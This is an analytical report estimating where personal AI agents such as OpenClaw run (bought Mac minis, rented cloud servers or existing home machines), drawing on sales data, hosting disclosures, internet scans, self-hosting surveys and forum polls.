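In August, The Information reported that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Mac minis and Mac Studios over several months. *OpenAI Buys Thousands Of Mac Minis Triggering Shortages* (Kanchwala, 2026) says OpenAI uses them for reinforcement learning and for agents that operate computers. Anthropic reportedly rents Mac minis through Amazon Web Services for similar work. OpenAI plans to buy more, according to Business Today's *OpenAI is buying thousands of Apple Mac Minis to train AI agents*.

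These articles all repeat one report, so they don't corroborate each other. NDTV Profit's *Why Is Chat-GPT Maker OpenAI Buying Tens Of Thousands Of Apple Mac* notes that neither OpenAI nor Apple has confirmed the quantity. KNTS reports in *Apple reportedly moved up Mac mini and Mac Studio launch* that Apple has not said business demand brought the August launch forward.

The purchases make technical sense, though. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that work. A model learning to operate a Mac needs a Mac to practise on, and a laboratory wants thousands of attempts to run at once. Namespace can run at most two virtual copies of macOS on each physical machine, so 10,000 simultaneous practice desktops would take 5,000 Macs, however many graphics processors the laboratory owned. OpenAI hasn't described its set-up, so this is only a likely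 reason for buying small desktops in bulk.

Mac minis bought for OpenAI's test racks count toward the same sales figures and come out of the same stock as those bought for home use, so sales and stock levels alone don't measure how many hobbyists are buying them.

### An upper bound on minis for personal agents

Apple publishes Mac revenue but not the number of Macs sold. Revenue, the mini's share of sales and its growth can still give a rough upper limit.

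| Quarter | Mac revenue in 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Implied revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $8.4 billion | 6% | $7.9 billion |
| April–June | $10.3 billion | 29% | $8.0 billion |
| July–September | $10.8 billion | 24% | $8.7 billion |

The 2026 figures come from The Next Web, Business Today and The Straits Times' *Apple sales meet estimates, though China is a weak spot* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2025 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2025) confirms the last figure for 2025. Over the nine months, Mac revenue rose from $24.6 billion to $29.5 billion.

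The generous calculation below uses assumptions that push the answer up. It uses average revenue of only $1,000 per Mac, since a lower average means more machines, and applies CIRP's American share of 3 per cent to the whole world. The other assumptions are that mini sales doubled in 2026, that they would otherwise have stayed level, and that every extra mini went to a private individual who wanted it for an agent. The moderate calculation uses guesses that seem more realistic.

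| Step | Generous | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per Mac | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Macs sold, January–September 2025 | 24.6 million | 18.9 million |
| Minis among them, at 3% | 740,000 | 570,000 |
| Growth in mini sales in 2026 | 100% | 50% |
| Extra minis sold in 2026 | 740,000 | 280,000 |
| Share of extra minis bought for personal agents | 100% | 50% |
| Minis bought for personal agents | 740,000 | 140,000 |

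Doubling is a bold assumption for a product with supply problems. Omdia estimates that mini shipments grew by a double-digit percentage in 2025, which is less than doubling. OpenClaw contributed almost nothing to that growth because it began only in November 2025. Apple's October 2024 redesign of the mini is a much more likely cause.

The share is the weakest input. CIRP's estimate covers only the United States, and the generous calculation implies sales of only about 1.2 million minis since the redesign, whereas Resell Calendar claims, without giving a source, that Apple had sold "millions". If the true worldwide share was 6 per cent, the ceiling doubles to about 1.5 million.

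Counting only extra sales could also miss some agent buyers. During a shortage, someone who wants a mini to run OpenClaw may buy one that another customer would otherwise have bought, leaving total sales unchanged. To be sure of including all such buyers, one would have to count every mini sold in the nine months, which again gives about 1.5 million under the generous assumptions.

OpenAI's purchases are small by comparison. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 100,000 machines, and all were minis, they would equal 3 to 14 per cent of the 740,000 minis in the generous 2025 baseline. They could still have made some versions sell out, especially those with a lot of memory.

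Apple's revenue doesn't help narrow the range much further. At $799 each, 740,000 extra minis would bring in about $0.6 billion, or an eighth of the $4.9 billion increase. Sims, in *iPhone and Mac sales surge push Apple's quarterly revenue to $109 billion*, thinks the MacBook Neo was probably the main driver of growth between April and June, with AI agents contributing less. For July to September, Mynavi News' *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収* (2026) credits the Neo and the MacBook Pro. Strong Mac results are therefore poor evidence of an agent boom, even though news reports often mention the two together.

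For comparison with this ceiling, the OpenClaw foundation claims that 4.5 million new agents are created each week. If one in six of them stayed in use, a single week would add 750,000 agents. This proves little about what share of agents run on minis, because several agents can run on one mini and most new agents may not last. But it suggests that minis bought this year could host only a minority of agents if even a modest fraction of those created remain active.

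### What a purchase leaves open

Tyler Cadwell, who sells engraved glassware in Arizona, takes his Mac mini into the desert in his Ford Bronco, according to The Next Web. He connects it to a battery and a satellite internet terminal and talks to his OpenClaw agent as he drives. The agent writes code and answers customers' emails. He pays Anthropic and OpenAI a few hundred dollars a month for the models it uses.

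The same article gives the Mac's unified memory as the technical reason for the mini's popularity, because it makes large models cheap to run locally. Cadwell's agent doesn't need that advantage because it uses only hosted models. Jacobs likewise describes the mini as "local AI infrastructure", but sales figures don't show whether buyers run local models or, like Cadwell, use only hosted ones.

The amount of memory would be a better clue to whether buyers want to run models locally. A base mini has too little for the stronger local models, so a buyer who pays for 32 GB or 64 GB is more likely to want to run one. Those versions were scarce in April, which suggests that some buyers did. But developers also need memory for ordinary programming work, AI companies were buying at the same time, and Apple doesn't publish sales by memory size.

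Some press reports confuse the Mac mini with the Mac Studio. TechSpot wrote that Apple had withdrawn a Mac mini with 512 GB of memory, but no such mini existed, and the withdrawn machine was a Mac Studio, as Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026) reported. The mini came with 512 GB of storage, which may explain the mistake. Even the new mini has at most 32 GB of memory with the M6 chip and 64 GB with the M5 Pro, according to ITPro's *Apple targets developer AI performance gains*, while the new Studio goes up to 512 GB.

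Anyone who thinks a Mac mini can have 512 GB of memory will greatly overestimate what hobbyists can run on one. At 4 bits per parameter, 64 GB could hold at most 128 billion parameters, with nothing left for the operating system or the context cache. The same calculation gives about a trillion for 512 GB.

A sale also doesn't show whether the agent is still running, since the buyer may have lost interest and turned the mini into a media player. Nor does the number of machines sold equal the number of owners, because one person may own several. The app developer Clément Sauvage told CNN that he had three minis running OpenClaw, one for his emails and to-do list, another for development, and a third to coordinate the other two.

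Sales figures also exclude agents that run on computers their owners already had. Resell Calendar notes that even old Intel minis can run OpenClaw. The ceiling of 740,000 therefore applies only to new purchases, and the total number of Macs that host agents could be higher.

### Other hardware

There is much less evidence about other machines. Nvidia is trying to sell the DGX Spark to the same enthusiasts, and OpenClaw was a major subject at the company's conference in March, according to Eadicicco, but that interest doesn't show how many machines were sold. The DGX Spark costs far more than a mini, so its buyers have a stronger reason to run a local model.

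Kanchwala also mentions reports that Nvidia's new RTX Spark chips for PCs sold out to distributors before any reached the shops. Distributors order what they expect to sell, and more when they fear a shortage. Their orders therefore reflect expectations about AI computers in general and don't show how many people will run an agent on one.

Jacobs reports, again without figures, that PC makers and component suppliers are showing renewed interest in high-memory systems for local models. Even so, The Next Web reports that IDC expects worldwide PC shipments to fall by 11.3 per cent in 2026, partly because of the memory shortage.

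The Raspberry Pi is a cheaper host than any of these machines, but people also buy it for many other projects, so even exact sales figures would reveal little about agents. The available figures for China aren't specific to agents either. Apple's revenue in Greater China rose by 21 per cent to $17.5 billion between July and September, but that total includes iPhones and everything else Apple sells there, so it can't show whether Chinese hobbyists are buying minis. Sales figures also don't count owners who rent a VPS instead of buying new hardware.

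## What hosting companies and internet scans show about rented servers

Hosting companies' records and security researchers' internet scans both show that tens of thousands of people have put OpenClaw on a rented server. That number is hard to compare with the number of agents on home computers, because home computers rarely respond to scans.

### What hosting companies have disclosed

DigitalOcean seems to be the only large host that has given a number. In February 2026 its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, told investors that customers had created nearly 30,000 one-click OpenClaw "droplets" (DigitalOcean's virtual servers) within days of the launch. Customers had also activated "thousands" of other OpenClaw deployments, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the earnings call.

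DigitalOcean has more than 680,000 customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *DigitalOcean tops second quarter expectations amid surging AI demand* (2026). If each OpenClaw droplet was created by a different customer, about 4 per cent of DigitalOcean's customers tried OpenClaw.

However, Srinivasan counted servers created, and a customer can delete one within hours. DigitalOcean must know how many are still running, but he didn't say. He was presenting the company as the natural place to run AI agents and introduced a new measure of AI revenue on the same call, so he had a reason to choose the larger number.

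DigitalOcean's revenue is too large to check the figure of 30,000 servers against. At $8.99 a month, the price its rival Hostinger charges for OpenClaw on a VPS, that many servers would bring in about $0.8 million a quarter, compared with DigitalOcean's total of $242 million for the last quarter of 2025.

It is also unclear what kind of servers these were, but most were probably ordinary ones, since an agent with a hosted model doesn't need a graphics processor. MarketBeat's *DigitalOcean Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, a machine-written summary, calls all 30,000 "GPU Droplets", which would mean that many owners could run a model on the rented machine. In the transcript, Srinivasan mentions a one-click GPU droplet as one way to run OpenClaw, but not when he gives the total.

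Hostinger has been less specific, saying in its announcement of one-click OpenClaw that the service was available to its 4.6 million customers. That figure is the size of its potential market, not a count of users. Hostinger charges $5.99 a month for managed OpenClaw, less than for the VPS version, and customers pay for the whole term upfront. Someone who loses interest in the second month may therefore leave an agent running until the plan expires.

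Hostinger's customers almost certainly use hosted models. They can connect the agent to a model with a ChatGPT subscription, AI credits bought from Hostinger or an API key from another provider. Another host, Vultr, also sells a ready-made OpenClaw server. It recommends 2 GB of memory and two processor cores for personal use, which is far too little to run a useful local model.

Many smaller companies also sell managed hosting. Manifest's *The Claw Market Map, Q1 2026* (2026) counts about a dozen providers of one-click OpenClaw, including Kilo, EveryClaw and ClawBox. It also mentions a website that tracks the revenue of more than 112 OpenClaw start-ups of all kinds, some of which earn over $40,000 a month. A start-up earning $40,000 a month entirely from hosting at Hostinger's managed price would have about 6,700 customers. Manifest sells software for this market and benefits from making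 it look big, but even by its figures, most of these companies seem small.

Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, which host many of the agents in China, don't seem to have published a count.

### How quickly servers disappear

The best data on how long such servers last come from scans for a different program, Ollama, which runs models locally. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but 16,059 answered on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses answered on only one day, and the median number of days was five.

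If OpenClaw droplets disappeared at the same rate, about 3,000 of DigitalOcean's 30,000 would still be running a year later. The true number is probably higher. A server can get a new address when its owner rebuilds it, and Xu and colleagues would then have counted it twice. OpenClaw owners may also keep their servers longer than people who are testing a model. Still, when many servers are short-lived, the total ever created can be many times larger than the number in use.

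### Where the agents that scans can find are running

An internet scan tries to connect to every public address and records any responses. OpenClaw is easy to recognise because its control panel is a web page with a distinctive title, normally on port 18789 (a numbered channel that a program listens on). Each address belongs to a network with a known operator, so researchers can look up whether it is in a data centre or on an ordinary internet provider's network.

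Several security companies ran such scans in early 2026. Censys (*OpenClaw in the Wild*) and Hunt.io (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026) searched for the page title. Bitsight scanned the default port every day for almost two weeks, as Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. Those instances shared 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The latest figures are second-hand, from longform.social's account of another Censys scan.

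| Scan | Date in 2026 | Instances | Split by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | At least 30% on Alibaba Cloud |
| Cruz | 27 January – 8 February | More than 30,000 in total | Cloud servers "the most common scenario", no percentage |
| Hunt.io | Published 3 February | 17,470 | 98.6% in hosting networks, 0.8% on internet providers' lines, 0.6% on business lines |
| SecurityScorecard | Published in February | More than 40,000 | No percentage |
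| Censys, according to longform.social | 31 March | 63,070 | About half on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, the rest across other clouds |

SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that SecurityScorecard's instances were "heavily concentrated" in major cloud and hosting networks.

Only Hunt.io gives a share for home connections. Of the 2,500 addresses it looked up, 20 (0.8%) were on internet providers' networks and 16 were on business lines, while DigitalOcean alone had 880. Hunt.io doesn't explain how it chose the addresses, and it mistakes OpenClaw's earlier names for separate programs. Neither problem is likely to change the basic result, because the other scans also found mostly cloud servers.

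The mix of hosts changed during the spring. DigitalOcean was the largest host in Hunt.io's sample, with 35 per cent. By the end of March, Tencent had about 14,000 instances, Alibaba 12,000 and Baidu 5,400. This fits the wave of Chinese interest in OpenClaw that *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes for that month.

Hunt.io concludes that "most OpenClaw deployments are intentional server-side installations". Its data support this only for agents that anyone on the internet can reach.

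### Why home agents are missing

Devices behind a home router normally share one public address. The router records each connection a device opens and lets the replies in, but it drops connections that start from outside because it has no record of which device they are for. A scan can therefore find a home machine only if the owner has set the router to forward a port to it.

Some internet providers put many households behind one address, which stops port forwarding on the home router from working. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that most traffic from very heavily shared addresses came from providers that serve end users, and 14 to 16 per cent from cloud providers. A VPS usually has its own public address, so strangers can reach any program listening on that address unless a firewall blocks them.

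Cruz describes a "LAN" option in OpenClaw that makes the program listen on all of the machine's network connections. On a home computer, this usually opens the control panel to other devices in the house, but on a VPS it can open the panel to the whole internet.

Owners of rented servers also have more reason to make the panel public. A VPS has no screen, so they have to reach the panel from another device. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted SSH tunnel for this, according to Censys, but making the panel public takes less effort. At home, the owner can use the panel on the machine itself. Telegram messages don't require an open port either, because the agent program starts the connection from inside the house.

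Internet scans also miss many agents on rented servers. Their owners may connect through SSH tunnels, a private network such as Tailscale, or Cloudflare Tunnels, which relay traffic through Cloudflare's network. Verified Images sells an OpenClaw server image on Amazon's cloud that by default accepts connections only from the machine itself. Managed hosts may put many customers' agents behind one login page, where a scan for OpenClaw's page title wouldn't find them.

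Scans can also make a smaller, opposite error by counting agents that run at home as cloud-hosted. Some owners run the agent at home and rent a cheap server only to relay traffic to it, and a scan would find the relay's address instead of the home one.

### Correcting for visibility

If one knew what share of each group a scan can find, the correction would be simple:

true cloud share = (C ÷ c) ÷ (C ÷ c + H ÷ h)

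Of the agents the scan found, C is the share in the cloud and H is the share at home. The visibility rate c is the share of all cloud agents that the scan could find, and h is the same rate for home agents.

In an invented example, a scan can find 20 per cent of cloud agents but only 1 per cent of home agents, and 90 per cent of the agents it finds are in the cloud. For every 100 agents found, the 90 cloud agents represent 90 ÷ 0.20 = 450 agents, and the 10 home agents represent 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000. The true cloud share is 450 out of 1,450, or about 31 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the scan.

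The table repeats the calculation with other invented rates. The last column uses Hunt.io's 98.6 per cent and treats everything outside hosting networks as home.

| Cloud agents visible | Home agents visible | True cloud share if 90% observed | True cloud share if 98.6% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 64% | 93% |
| 20% | 1% | 31% | 77% |
| 50% | 1% | 15% | 58% |
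| 20% | 0.2% | 8% | 41% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 1% | 6% |

The result depends only on the ratio between the two visibility rates. If cloud agents are 20 times as visible as home agents, the result is the same whether the rates are 20 and 1 per cent or 40 and 2 per cent.

DigitalOcean's disclosure allows a rough check on the cloud rate. If DigitalOcean hosted 35 per cent of all 17,470 instances, as it did in Hunt.io's sample, it had about 6,100, or a fifth of the nearly 30,000 droplets. GeoDataViewer's undated *OpenClaw Exposure Map* lists 7,942 instances on DigitalOcean, which would be about a quarter. The true rate could be higher, since customers had presumably deleted some droplets before the scan and may have created others after it. It could be lower, because the 30,000 exclude the "thousands" of other deployments. Still, 20 per cent looks like a reasonable guess.

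No similar figure exists for home agents. Assuming scans can find 20 per cent of cloud agents, Hunt.io's split between cloud and home agents would imply equal total numbers of each if scans could find about 1 in 340 home agents. If scans could find a smaller share, most agents would be at home.

A rate below 1 in 340 is quite possible. The owner of a home agent would have to make OpenClaw reachable from outside and also set up the router, and someone who chats with the agent through Telegram has little reason to do either. But tutorials often lead beginners to make mistakes, and it would take few such mistakes to push the rate above 1 in 340. Hunt.io's 98.6 per cent is therefore compatible with either a large cloud majority or a large home majority.

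The scans are more useful as a minimum for rented servers. Nearly all of the 63,070 instances at the end of March were in the cloud, if longform.social's account is right. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address, which would put them on roughly 45,000 machines. The moderate estimate of 140,000 Mac minis bought for agents between January and September implies about 47,000 by the end of March, if purchases were spread evenly. The scans miss many rented servers, perhaps most, so rented servers probably outnumbered minis bought for agents by then. Some of the rented servers belong to businesses or are decoys set up by security researchers, but those would have to be a large share for the minis to outnumber the rest. The comparison also leaves out computers that people already owned.

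### Exposed Ollama servers

Scans for Ollama give very different results for home connections. They also show which models are on a machine, because an open Ollama server lists its models to anyone who queries it.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported the study in January. SentinelOne classified the servers in two ways and got different figures for the share in homes. Xu and colleagues used a third method, reverse DNS, which looks up the name attached to an IP address. The name often reveals the type of connection, for example if it contains "adsl" or the name of a cloud company.

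| Study and method | Home and telecom | Cloud and hosting | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne, type of network | 56% | No figure | 19% |
| SentinelOne, tier of provider | 32% | 32% on the largest clouds, more on smaller hosts | 16% |
| Xu and colleagues, all addresses | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| Xu and colleagues, only addresses with a name | 22% | 57% | 21% |

The 56 per cent figure overestimates the share of homes because it covers all fixed-line telecom networks, which also serve offices. Both studies also counted addresses over many months, and internet providers often give a household a new address, so one home PC can appear several times. Xu and colleagues' 10 per cent is probably too low, because more than half of all addresses had no name and some of those must be homes.

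Home connections make up a smaller share of the servers that stay online. Among addresses that answered on more than 180 days, Xu and colleagues classified 21 per cent as VPS hosting and 1 per cent as residential. Part of this difference arises because home IP addresses change. But SentinelOne found that servers on home and telecom networks held more models on average and were less likely to be running one at the time of the scan. That would fit gaming PCs whose owners try many models and use them occasionally.

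Even at 10 per cent, the home share for Ollama is far above the 1 or 2 per cent that Hunt.io found outside hosting networks for OpenClaw. People who run software at home evidently do open ports when they have a reason. Someone with a graphics card at home, for example, may open a port to use its models from a laptop elsewhere. OpenClaw users can already reach their agents through a messaging app. The hardware that local models need is probably another reason for the difference.

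Most of the models were small. SentinelOne found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26 per cent of servers, and smaller ones were almost as common. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and 72 per cent of the quantized versions used 4 bits. By January 2026, Xu and colleagues were finding smollm2:135m on about 6,400 servers a day, roughly two in five of those online. It has 135 million parameters, 200 times fewer than Qwen3.6 27B, and is too small to run an agent. People probably install it as a quick test and then forget about it.

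SentinelOne also reports that 48 per cent of servers advertised tool calling and describes them as "configured for action". That description is too strong, because Ollama labels a model as supporting tool calls whether or not the owner has connected any tools. These servers could serve an agent, but many probably never have.

People use Ollama for many other things, such as chatting, programming and searching their own documents. One of the most common models in Xu and colleagues' data, nomic-embed-text, turns documents into lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning, and it can't write text.

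An owner who runs OpenClaw and Ollama on the same PC doesn't need to open either program to the internet. By default, both accept connections only from the machine itself. Scans are therefore least likely to find agents that run entirely at home.

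## What community surveys and forum polls show

Surveys can reach owners whose machines internet scans can't find. Several fairly large surveys cover people who run their own servers, and rougher tallies cover people who run local models, but there seems to be no reliable poll of people who own persistent agents.

### What self-hosters already used

Self-hosters run services such as photo libraries, film collections and smart-home controls on machines they manage themselves. They were an obvious early audience for OpenClaw because many already had a computer that stayed on all day.

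The most detailed hardware figures come from deployn's *Self-Hosted Survey 2024*, which its creator posted on r/selfhosted, a Reddit forum for self-hosting. It drew 2,181 responses between 7 August and 28 September 2024, about three-quarters of them in the first four days. Respondents could tick several answers to the question "Which devices do you use for self-hosting?"

| Device | 2023 | 2024 |
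|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer, usually a Raspberry Pi | 48% | 47% |
| Self-built server | 46% | 46% |
| Small desktop | 39% | 46% |
| VPS | 28% | 26% |
| Ready-made network storage box | 24% | 24% |
| Ready-made server | 20% | 19% |
| Other desktop | 12% | 14% |
| Cloud server | 14% | 12% |
| Laptop | 10% | 10% |
| Mac, including the Mac mini | 3% | 4% |

Respondents ticked about two and a half kinds of device on average, so the figures don't show which machine handled most of the workload. At most 37.5 per cent can have been renting, since that is the combined share for "VPS" and "cloud server" if nobody ticked both, and more than six in ten ticked neither.

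Few self-hosters used a Mac as a server, although many used one as a personal computer. In deployn's *Self-Hosted Community Survey* (2025), which had 891 responses, 34 per cent regularly used macOS on their personal computers, compared with about 32 per cent in the 2024 edition. Only 3 per cent chose macOS as the "primary host operating system or platform" on their self-hosting hardware. Proxmox, a Linux-based system that divides one computer into several virtual ones, came first with 42 per cent.

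The largest survey of this kind comes from selfh.st, a website and newsletter about self-hosting. *2025 Self-Host User Survey Results* (Sholly, 2025) reports 4,081 completed responses. According to Linuxiac's *Self-Hosters Confirm It Again* (2025), Linux was again far ahead, at 81 per cent, and 45 per cent of respondents used Proxmox. Raspberry Pi OS had 24 per cent and Windows Server just under 6.

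A self-hoster with Proxmox can add OpenClaw by creating one more virtual machine, without buying or renting anything. If many self-hosters took up agents, most of them probably put the agent program on a Linux machine they already had at home. Those agents would be missing from hardware sales figures, hosting companies' records and nearly all the scans.

All three surveys came before the OpenClaw boom. selfh.st was collecting answers in October 2025, before OpenClaw existed (tofu, *2025 Self-Host User Survey*, 2025). It published the results on 21 November, when the program was at most a few weeks old (selfh.st, *Self-Host Weekly (21 November 2025)*, 2025). The surveys can therefore show what hardware people had before agents arrived, but not what they chose for an agent.

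People who run agents may well have less reason than deployn's respondents to keep a server at home. In 2024, 54 per cent of those respondents ran Home Assistant, which controls lights, heating and other household devices, and 51 per cent ran Jellyfin, which streams films from the owner's own collection. Both are good reasons to have a home server. Among those with a storage box, nearly two-thirds had more than 10 terabytes, which would be expensive to rent. An agent that calls a hosted model needs almost no storage and may not need to control household devices, so a cheap VPS suits it much better than it suits a film library.

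Respondents were also experienced. Only about 5 per cent had just started or hadn't started at all. OpenClaw attracted people who had never run a server, and they are the most likely customers for managed hosting or a new Mac mini, which wouldn't have appealed much to someone who already had a self-built Linux server.

The surveys are also limited geographically. The 2024 selfh.st survey received about 3,700 responses, 964 of them from the United States and 430 from Germany (selfh.st, 2024). Surveys that circulate on English-language forums probably reach few owners in China, where scans found many of the exposed agents.

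### How often self-hosters open a port

deployn's 2025 survey also bears on the main uncertainty in the internet scans, which is how many home agents a scan can find. About 68 per cent of respondents made some of their services reachable from the internet, and another 26 per cent did so only through a VPN, a private encrypted connection.

The most common method, used by about 69 per cent, was a reverse proxy, a program that receives all incoming web traffic and passes each request to the right service. A scan of OpenClaw's default port would normally miss an agent behind a reverse proxy, because the proxy answers on the standard web ports. Tailscale, used by 34 per cent, and Cloudflare Tunnel, used by 22 per cent, also hide a home machine from scans. But 11 per cent forwarded a port straight to the service, which a scan can find.

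With Hunt.io's numbers, cloud and home agents would be equally common if scans could find about 1 in 340 home agents. If 3 in 100 people running OpenClaw at home forwarded a port to it, roughly 91 per cent of all agents would be in the cloud. Port forwarding is common enough among self-hosters to make that rate possible.

It is still weak evidence for a cloud majority. People open a port to a photo library so that relatives can see the photos, but an agent's control panel has only one user, who can message the agent through Telegram anyway. Experienced self-hosters may also avoid exposing a program that can read their email.

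The survey is weak evidence of which hosting companies people use. Hetzner, a German company, led with 26 per cent, and DigitalOcean had 10 per cent. But all the percentages are consistent with a total of 77 answers, so DigitalOcean's share was probably eight people, too few to compare with its 35 per cent in Hunt.io's scan.

### What local-model users own

Hugging Face has much more hardware data. Hugging Face's *Hardware* explains that the site invites users to list the graphics cards, processors or Apple chips they own, then helps them find models that will run on that hardware. The list appears on a user's public profile unless they hide it.

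By May 2026, 297,135 users had filled it in. Hugging Face (2026) published the 100 most common entries, which cover 140,141 of these people.

| Hardware listed | Users | Share of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 60,120 | 43% |
| Chip that combines processor and graphics, nearly always Apple's | 50,077 | 36% |
| Processor only | 17,841 | 13% |
| Processor and graphics card together | 12,103 | 9% |

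The two rows with a graphics card add up to 52 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for Apple chips. The real gap is probably wider, because PC owners are spread over hundreds of combinations of processor and card, many too rare to make the top 100. Apple makes only a few chips, so most of its users are presumably on the list. If all of them were, Apple's share of the full 297,135 would be 16 per cent.

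Among people interested enough in local models to fill in the form, PCs with graphics cards seem to be clearly more common than Macs. The data can't show how many of the Macs are minis. The largest Apple group, with 16,639 users, has M4 chips, which Apple also put in laptops and the iMac.

Much of this hardware is too small for a good agent. The most common graphics card was the RTX 3060, with 4,737 users. Hugging Face attributes its popularity to the version with 12 GB of memory, but even that version can't hold the 4-bit file of either Qwen3.6 model. Its owners can run a smaller model, move part of a larger one into slower system memory, or call a hosted model.

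Users of r/LocalLLaMA, the main Reddit forum for local models, often complain about the same shortage of memory. *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), an anonymous analysis from Verum Research, lists 16 GB cards that can't run a 27-billion-parameter model well among the most frequent complaints in May 2026. The sample is small, and people whose hardware works have less reason to post. But the complaint is consistent with the Hugging Face data, where many people have less memory than the popular models need.

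Among Mac owners on Hugging Face with an M3-generation chip, only 22 per cent had the basic version. The rest had a Pro, Max or Ultra, which can come with more memory. These are very different machines from the cheapest Mac mini that someone might buy to run OpenClaw with Claude. But many of these owners probably bought a powerful laptop for other work as well, so the pattern doesn't prove that they chose it for local models.

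Hugging Face warns that people usually list one machine even if they own several, and that the data almost certainly undercount cloud computing. A listed graphics card may also belong to someone who mostly plays games and tried a model once.

### One Hacker News thread, counted in two ways

In June 2026 someone asked on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, "Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?" The investor Tunguz (2026), in *5x for Free*, counted how often the replies mentioned each model and tool. TechStackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?* counted the people who had used each one themselves, with each person counted once. Claude drafted that article and a human editor reviewed it, so its numbers may contain mistakes, but it lists the commenters included in each count.

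| Model or tool | Mentions, according to Tunguz | People with first-hand use, according to TechStackups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 33% for the 35B-A3B version, 20% for the 27B | 57 |
| Gemma 4 | In the top four | 18 |
| DeepSeek | In the top four | 6 |
| Pi, a coding agent | 49% of agent mentions | 20 |
| OpenCode, another coding agent | 45% of agent mentions | 11 |

Qwen is far ahead of other local models by either method. More people in the thread ran it than ran all other local models combined. Its two main versions are also the ones that fit on a 24 GB card, so its lead makes technical sense.

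The other rows show that mentions can be a misleading measure of use. Pi and OpenCode had almost the same number of mentions, but nearly twice as many people had used Pi. DeepSeek reached the top four although only six people ran any of its models at home. TechStackups says most of those who named DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi either used them as hosted models or wished they could run them locally. Verum Research found a more extreme case on r/LocalLLaMA, where Claude had 13 mentions and the local-model program Ollama had 18. Nobody runs Claude at home, and the posters were using it as a standard of quality for local models.

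The hardware in the thread was more expensive than the hardware reported on Hugging Face. Twenty-one people used Macs with Apple chips, often with 96 to 128 GB of memory, and 23 used a graphics card. Another eight had an AMD Ryzen AI Max machine and seven had a DGX Spark. Only five used the RTX 3090, even though the article calls it the best value.

This thread is weak evidence about persistent agents because the question was about coding, and people usually open a coding agent for a particular job and close it afterwards. Only four people mentioned using Hermes Agent, and TechStackups doesn't list OpenClaw among the tools.

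Most of the people who had tried a local model also said it couldn't fully replace the best hosted ones for serious daily work. Some used both, including one commenter who ran Qwen 3.6 27B on a home graphics card for all his personal projects and used Claude for his job. He counts as a Qwen user in the table, but the thread doesn't show which model processed more of his tokens.

### Polls of agent owners

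People ask agent owners what their agents run on, but nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample. Most of the available information is anecdotes and marketing.

The largest collection is Nous Research's *User Stories & Use Cases*, with 395 accounts of Hermes Agent from X, Reddit, GitHub, blogs and other places. The set-ups vary widely. A collectibles shop runs its agent on a $12 VPS. One man's agent runs on a Mac mini and built a home safety system for his 89-year-old grandfather. Another person uses a Raspberry Pi to grow mushrooms. One user runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on his two DGX Sparks as the "brain" of an assistant coach in a football game he made.

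These stories show that the set-ups exist and work for somebody, but not how common each one is, because Nous Research chose the stories to show off the program. It would probably not have chosen one about an agent that sends its owner a weather forecast from an old laptop. Many of the stories also come from businesses, and many don't name the machine or the model.

The Indian payments company Razorpay gives an unusually clear figure for how many installed agents are active. It has given more than 220 employees an always-on Hermes agent each, and about 84 of these agents (38 per cent) work on a typical day. The rate might be higher among hobbyists because they chose to install an agent, or lower because nobody pays them to use it. Either way, a poll counting people who have an agent would get a very different total from one counting people whose agent did anything that day.

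Companies also make confident claims without a count to support them. Akamai, which sells cloud computing, writes that "most people are running OpenClaw on their laptops", then explains how to move the agent to a cloud server. Akamai benefits if readers think running the agent on a laptop is a problem. Its claim also contradicts Hunt.io's equally doubtful claim that most installations were on servers.

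The local-AI community has had trouble estimating its own size. In January 2026, *Who's running local AI workstations in 2026?* (Blue_Cosma, 2026) asked Hacker News users about their set-ups. Blue_Cosma had worked on private AI systems for three years but still couldn't tell how big the market was, and kept meeting more people who were researching local AI than had deployed it. The post had three comments after 11 hours.

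A similar question on X got more answers. An account that gives tips on Hermes Agent asked what people interested in local AI were really running, because everyone talked as if they had a DGX Spark. ailocal's *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter drafted with AI, lists five of the replies, two of them from people who had one. The DGX Spark accounted for 7 of 59 hardware reports (12 per cent) in the coding thread on Hacker News and 1,241 of 297,135 users (0.4 per cent) on Hugging Face.

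Hugging Face's figure is probably somewhat low, since people tend to list only one machine, but a nearly thirtyfold difference for the same computer is hard to explain without selection bias. Someone with a $150 graphics card can fill in a profile in a few seconds, but has less reason to join a public conversation about impressive hardware.

### How a poll can show 70 per cent when the truth is 10

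Suppose a forum for local models polls its members who own agents, and 70 per cent say their agent uses a local model. Suppose also that only 10,000 of all 100,000 agent owners, or 10 per cent, use one.

| | Owners with a local model | Owners with only hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Read the forum | 3,000 (30%) | 1,800 (2%) |
| Answer the poll | 210 (7% of readers) | 90 (5% of readers) |

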